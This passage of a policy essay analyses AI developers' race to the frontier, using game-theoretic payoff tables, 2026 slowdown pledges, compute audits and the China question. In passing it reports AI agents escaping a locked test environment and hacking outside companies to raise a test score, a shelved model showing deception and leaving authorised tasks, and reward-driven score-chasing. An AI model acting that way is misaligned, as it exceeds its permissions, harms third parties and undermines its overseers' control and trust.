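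GovAI concludes that, on balance, it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it will not follow in practice. Such honesty helps outsiders plan, because they know what to expect. The argument is weaker as a defence of the company, which could have chosen to follow the commitment. The competition that made a pause unattractive was also foreseeable, since Anthropic's 2023 policy had referred to a possible race to the bottom.

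In a second post, Mowshowitz calls Anthropic's new policy a plan of action rather than a set of commitments, because it depends on what Anthropic considers a strong argument and the company can change it at any time. He also reports a test proposed by the AI policy analyst Peter Wildeford, under which Anthropic's experiment in voluntary self-government has largely failed if the company is ahead and still does not follow the rules it recommends to the whole industry. The test is fair, since the written policy requires a delay in that situation and no careless competitor would be close enough to serve as an excuse.

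Amodei still rejects a general pause, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". This is the reckless-rival argument, although he denies that Anthropic's strategy is to rush to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. He wants companies and governments to slow down together, and says Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely.

When Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, he went further, promising that the company would pace its training and releases, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe and would remain under human control (Los Angeles Times, *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup*, 2026). He attached no condition about competitors. The written policy does have such conditions, and the board and the trust have procedures for applying the policy but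 not the speech.

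## Restraint that depends on what others do

An override has to be a last resort. Walzer expected leaders to look first for permitted ways to fight, and the International Court of Justice rejected Hungary's claim partly because Hungary had other options, even though they were more expensive. For someone who fears a reckless rival, the obvious permitted option is to propose joint restraint to the rival. A claimant who has never made that offer needs a good reason to think it would fail.

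### Two games that look alike

Suppose two AI developers must each decide whether to hold back or race, and each puts these values on the outcomes:

| | The other holds back | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| We hold back | 10 | 0 |
| We race | 7 | 3 |

Game theorists call this an *assurance game*. Both sides like joint restraint best, but each fears holding back alone. If the other side holds back with probability *p*, holding back is worth 10*p* on average, and racing is worth 7*p* + 3(1 − *p*), or 3 + 4*p*. Holding back does at least as well as racing when *p* is 50 per cent or higher.

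If racing alone were worth 12 instead of 7, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma, and neither side would hold back even if it were sure that the other would. In the payoffs that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum proposed for a race to AGI, racing alone is worth the same as joint restraint, which puts the race on the border between the two games.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) presents the AI companies' position as a prisoner's dilemma. The companies describe something closer to an assurance game, in which each would hold back if it were confident the others would too. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Altman and Brockman complained of making safety decisions "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards". In a prisoner's dilemma, that knowledge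 would not change their choice. But it is easy to claim a preference for joint restraint, and a company that hoped to race while others held back would claim it too. Willingness to accept inspection is better evidence, because a company with that plan would have the most to lose from being inspected.

### What raises the odds and what lowers them

Suppose we think a rival is 40 per cent likely to be holding back. Racing is then slightly better for us, at 4.6 against 4. Now suppose an inspector clears 90 per cent of developers that are holding back and mistakenly clears 20 per cent of those that are racing. If the inspector clears our rival, the chance that it is holding back rises to 75 per cent, and restraint becomes the better choice, at 7.5 against 6. If the rival instead wrote its own report, and would have claimed restraint either way, the chance would stay at 40 per cent.

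Inspection also shortens the time anyone spends restrained alone. If we would notice a breach early enough to catch up, holding back alone might be worth 2 instead of 0, and a 25 per cent chance that the rival matches our restraint would be enough to justify it. Fast detection can make restraint worthwhile even in a prisoner's dilemma. A rival that expects us to start racing as soon as it does can't count on racing alone, so it is choosing between mutual restraint, worth 10, and a mutual race, worth 3.

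Public talk of an unavoidable race has the opposite effect on both sides at once. Suppose each side thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the other will hold back, so both hold back. If a speech lowers that estimate to 45 per cent, racing becomes the better choice for both, although neither side's goals have changed. Each will then see the other race and conclude that the speech was right.

Assurance is harder to reach with more rivals. If we face four rivals who decide independently, and a single racer is enough to spoil restraint for everyone else, each rival must be about 84 per cent likely to hold back to give an even chance that all four do.

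### Promises with conditions attached

A conditional commitment needs a default for when developers aren't sure what the others are doing. One developer might hold back until it sees good evidence that a rival is racing. Another might go ahead until it sees good evidence that its rivals are careful, which is roughly what Anthropic's present policy allows. Two developers will stay restrained if both hold back by default, but if both go ahead by default, neither will ever start holding back, even if each would much prefer joint restraint.

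Anthropic's first slowdown pledge, in June 2026, applied only if every rival did the same. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, recalls describing it as "a pledge that never has to be kept, because one of them never will". That criticism goes too far, because a conditional offer can persuade a reluctant rival to agree. But whoever makes the offer gives up nothing until somebody accepts, so the offer is weak evidence that they would hold back.

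A developer can get round the problem by taking a small step first and asking the others to match it. Amodei did this in September. He committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's, and called on governments to require the same of its competitors. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Altman soon announced OpenAI would admit evaluators too. A modest step was enough to bring in Anthropic's closest competitor, but admitting evaluators demands far less of a developer than slowing down does.

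OpenAI's 2018 charter makes a promise that is conditional in another way. If a careful rival is close to AGI, OpenAI will stop competing with it and help it instead. The charter gives a better-than-even chance of success within two years as a typical trigger. OpenAI decides for itself whether a rival is close enough and careful enough, and it is still competing with all its rivals. Altman and Brockman did not mention the promise in their November statement. They wrote that developers "must continue to compete commercially and nationally" while agreeing on common standards, and that they did not want a race with a sole winner. A company with this view has little occasion to stop competing with anyone, so the promise is dormant at best.

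### What the companies and their staff proposed in 2026

These companies have discussed joint limits before. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) suggested that developers might agree to cap how fast AI capability grows each year, and that an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency should inspect the largest projects.

The proposals of 2026 followed a security incident at OpenAI. On 21 July the company disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and broken into at least two outside companies while trying to improve their score on a cybersecurity test. A week later, employees of the leading laboratories published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". More than 1,200 people signed it, including some senior executives (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The signers asked the US government to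 support an international effort to build the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not yet ask anyone to slow down (quoted in Lifland, Halstead and colleagues 2026, *How to pace the US frontier*). The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, argued for starting early because, without groundwork, governments and companies will be unable to coordinate or will have to do it by much worse means.

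On 12 September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, saying that progress in capabilities must slow now. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and he feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents like OpenAI's could take over the entire internet. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers, but that an extra year or two spent on alignment now could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed starting with evaluators inside each company, then setting common standards and speed limits among companies in democratic countries, and then trying to reach agreement with authoritarian governments.

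Later that month six technology executives, Amodei and Musk among them, signed a White House accord on what President Trump calls "super intelligence". They promised internal controls, a team to check those controls, an outside auditor and oversight by a board committee. The accord sets no limit on speed, and nobody can enforce it in court, as Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* points out. Trump called it "morally binding", but at the same event he told foreign governments, in effect, that only winning counted. He said that "whoever wins super intelligence wins" and that there would probably be no second place, according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord*.

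In November Amodei outlined legislation based on his plan. Companies would have to assess the risks of training models and using them internally, as well as of selling them, submit to outside tests, and admit evaluators. They would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build its successor. Gupta's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI 'speed limits', delays next frontier model* quotes Amodei comparing this wait to a "control rod", the part that slows a nuclear reactor. The government could also stop a company from training or using models that were too capable for its safeguards.

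On the same day, Altman and Brockman proposed evolving limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. For the first, the main requirement would be that people can still monitor what the model is doing. Four days later, Anthropic's chief science officer replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), welcoming the offer but disputing the proposed yardstick.

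| Proposal | Who must agree | How others would check | Rivals abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' letter, July | The US government, then other countries | The signers want someone to develop the means | Inside the same international effort |
| Amodei, September | Nobody for the first step, democratic countries for the second, authoritarian ones for the third | Evaluators inside each company | Seek agreement, but keep export controls |
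| Amodei, November | Congress, and the president unless Congress overrides a veto | Government or licensed testers, and evaluators inside companies | Tighten controls on chips and on copying models |
| Altman and Brockman, November | Every leading laboratory | A shared measure of capability, with no inspector named | National competition continues, with no country named |
| Kaplan, December | Laboratories that adopt shared measures | Several measures together, and resident auditors | Not the subject |

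### What an inspector would measure

An agreement to slow down needs a measure of speed, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed perplexity in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text after the first stage of training, with lower figures meaning better prediction. On the logarithmic scale OpenAI uses, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 scored 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at about 0.7 but doesn't know what they will be. He wants developers to agree on a figure they will not go below until they have reached a stated milestone in monitoring.

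He conceded that laboratories use different test data, so their figures are hard to compare, and that perplexity misses whatever a model gains from later training. Kaplan showed how much it misses, and *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, gives some of his numbers. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a figure of 0.876 and its o3 had 0.902, but o3 scored 149 on an index of general capability and GPT-4.5 only 137. A limit of 0.88 would therefore have stopped the weaker model and let the stronger one through. It would also have pushed companies towards reinforcement learning, the later stage of training, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to chase scores. Kaplan would combine several measures with resident auditors and a delay before a company uses a new model internally.

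InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI computed its figures on its own private code, so outsiders cannot verify them. OpenAI is in the position of the rival in the earlier example that writes its own report. Publishing the figures still gave competitors useful information, so OpenAI gave up more to send this signal than it would have by only making a promise.

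Computing power may be easier to audit. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each company log every job its chips run and publish the share that goes to making AI more capable. In their illustration, that share is 66 per cent without a slowdown and 20 per cent with one. They think a simple version would be too easy to cheat, but that stronger audits could hold the error to about 6 per cent even if companies tried to deceive the auditors. Audits that accurate would catch a company that secretly went back to 66 per cent, but might miss one that exceeded the limit by a single point.

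Someone must also decide which jobs count as capabilities activities. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, note that counting everything an AI company does would be the simplest definition and the hardest to evade, but it would also restrict safety research. They propose a narrower definition that resolves doubtful cases against the company.

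Evaluators inside the companies could check such records. Mowshowitz reports in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has given them the full access it promised, partly because the companies have trade secrets to protect. Even partial access can produce unwelcome findings. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that METR, using Anthropic's internal data, found in November that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. Amodei published his call to slow down while METR was still at work.

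### The rival abroad

The usual reason for refusing to slow down is that China would not. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese laboratories are six or seven months behind, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not learn from American models and methods. If American companies held each new model back for six months, Chinese companies would have to wait six months longer to learn from it, and the gap might hardly change. Limits on American computing power or automated research would shrink the American lead, but probably not eliminate it. Lifland and colleagues also expect an American slowdown to slow China, since Chinese companies would have less to copy or steal.

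These estimates assume that China could not soon replace what it now learns from America. If they are roughly right, holding back alone is worth more than 0 to the United States. If it is worth more than 3, the value of racing when China also races, the United States would do better to hold back whatever China did.

Amodei's export controls have the same aim. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), in November he asked Congress to block shipments of chips and chip-making equipment to China and to end remote access from China to data centres. A longer lead would give American companies room to be careful. But the controls also lower the chance of agreement, because China has less reason to trust a partner that is trying to keep it behind. After the September essay, the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quoted by Alberto, called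 the plan an attempt "to curb China's AI development through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". An advocate of both policies has to judge which effect is larger.

The companies that want to slow down have made agreement harder. In an essay on two scenarios for 2028, Anthropic argued that "Democracies, not authoritarian regimes, must lead in AI development and deployment". A Chinese official who reads this has little reason to believe that Anthropic would accept equal restraint. Amodei did welcome the White House's steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. The hotline is a modest place to begin, because each side can learn from it how the other behaves when something goes wrong.

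### Whose advantage the rules would serve

Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that established companies shape to their own advantage. A Tech Trenches post develops the argument, saying that a company that has just raised $81 billion can afford tests, resident evaluators and long waits much more easily than a smaller one trying to catch up. The post also says that Anthropic had been promoting a much weaker draft bill in October. Under that draft, only the Commerce Department could have gone to court to stop a model, and it would have had to show an imminent danger of losses above $1 billion, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The draft would also have overridden some state laws.

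The charge has some force against the draft but less against the November plan, which would let states go further and would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, including Anthropic. Any joint restraint among competitors will also look a little like a cartel, and Amodei admits that some forms are legally difficult without government support. But a rule can be needed even if a company gains from it. The sensible response to suspicion is to have someone other than the leading companies set the thresholds and exemptions.

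Passing such a law will be hard because the president opposes binding rules. Wiblin explains in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that overriding a veto takes 67 votes in the Senate, where Democrats will hold 56 seats, and 290 in the House, where they will hold at least 250. Even if every Democrat voted to override, eleven Republican senators and up to forty Republican representatives would have to join them.

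### The case for a general pause

Some critics think all these plans are too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) describes a proposal by Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders to permanently ban superintelligent AI. If nobody knows how to control such a system, building it more slowly may only postpone the disaster. A halt is also easier to check than a slowdown, because inspectors don't have to argue over which research counts or whether a company's safeguards are good enough.

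Amodei gives three reasons for rejecting a pause: authoritarian states might build AI first, the world would lose great benefits, and he believes that companies can build AI safely. Mowshowitz points out that the first is an objection only to pausing alone. It doesn't apply to a pause that includes China, and he wants Amodei to say whether he would favour one. The other two objections do apply to a joint pause, but they concern the benefits and dangers of AI rather than what a reckless rival might do.

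During a long pause, chips and methods would probably go on improving for other purposes, so the first party to break the pause would gain more each year. Racing alone might be worth 7 at the start and 12 a decade later. It would then be worth more than mutual restraint, which turns an assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma. Inspectors would therefore have to become stricter as the pause went on.

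### Companies that held back alone

Several recent cases count against the claim that no company can hold back alone. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release the next month. Reuters reported that the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, and that the Wall Street Journal had learned of more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. That month OpenAI also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, which it said came "at a real competitive cost".

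Moonshot, a Chinese company, removed material on cyberattacks from the training of its Kimi K3.1 Pro model, released in October. The Next Web reported that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent. The previous model had scored 33 per cent, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the possible improvement. In early December, the model still led the open-weight models (which anyone can download) on one independent index.

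Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and is testing a 14-day wait before a new model may help build another. The 14-day wait is less than a quarter of the shortest wait Amodei wants the law to require. Outsiders cannot check either date, as Tech Trenches complains. Its author still believes something was delayed, because Anthropic had already disclosed the postponement in its share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk.

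So companies can hold back without an agreement and stay in business. One company that has done so is in the country Americans most often name as the reckless rival. These examples refute the absolute form of the claim. A company that makes the claim should at least explain why it cannot do what its competitors have already done.

The evidence does not show much more than this. A model that deceives its users is a poor product, so OpenAI had commercial reasons to hold it back, and it released a successor in November. Moonshot published its model's weights, so others can try to train the missing skill back in. Anthropic's shares rose on the day Amodei announced the delay, so investors do not seem to have expected six weeks to cost much, though part of the rise may have come from index funds that had to buy the shares. Each company gave up weeks or a few points on a test, and none has yet had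 to watch a careless rival stay ahead of it for a year.
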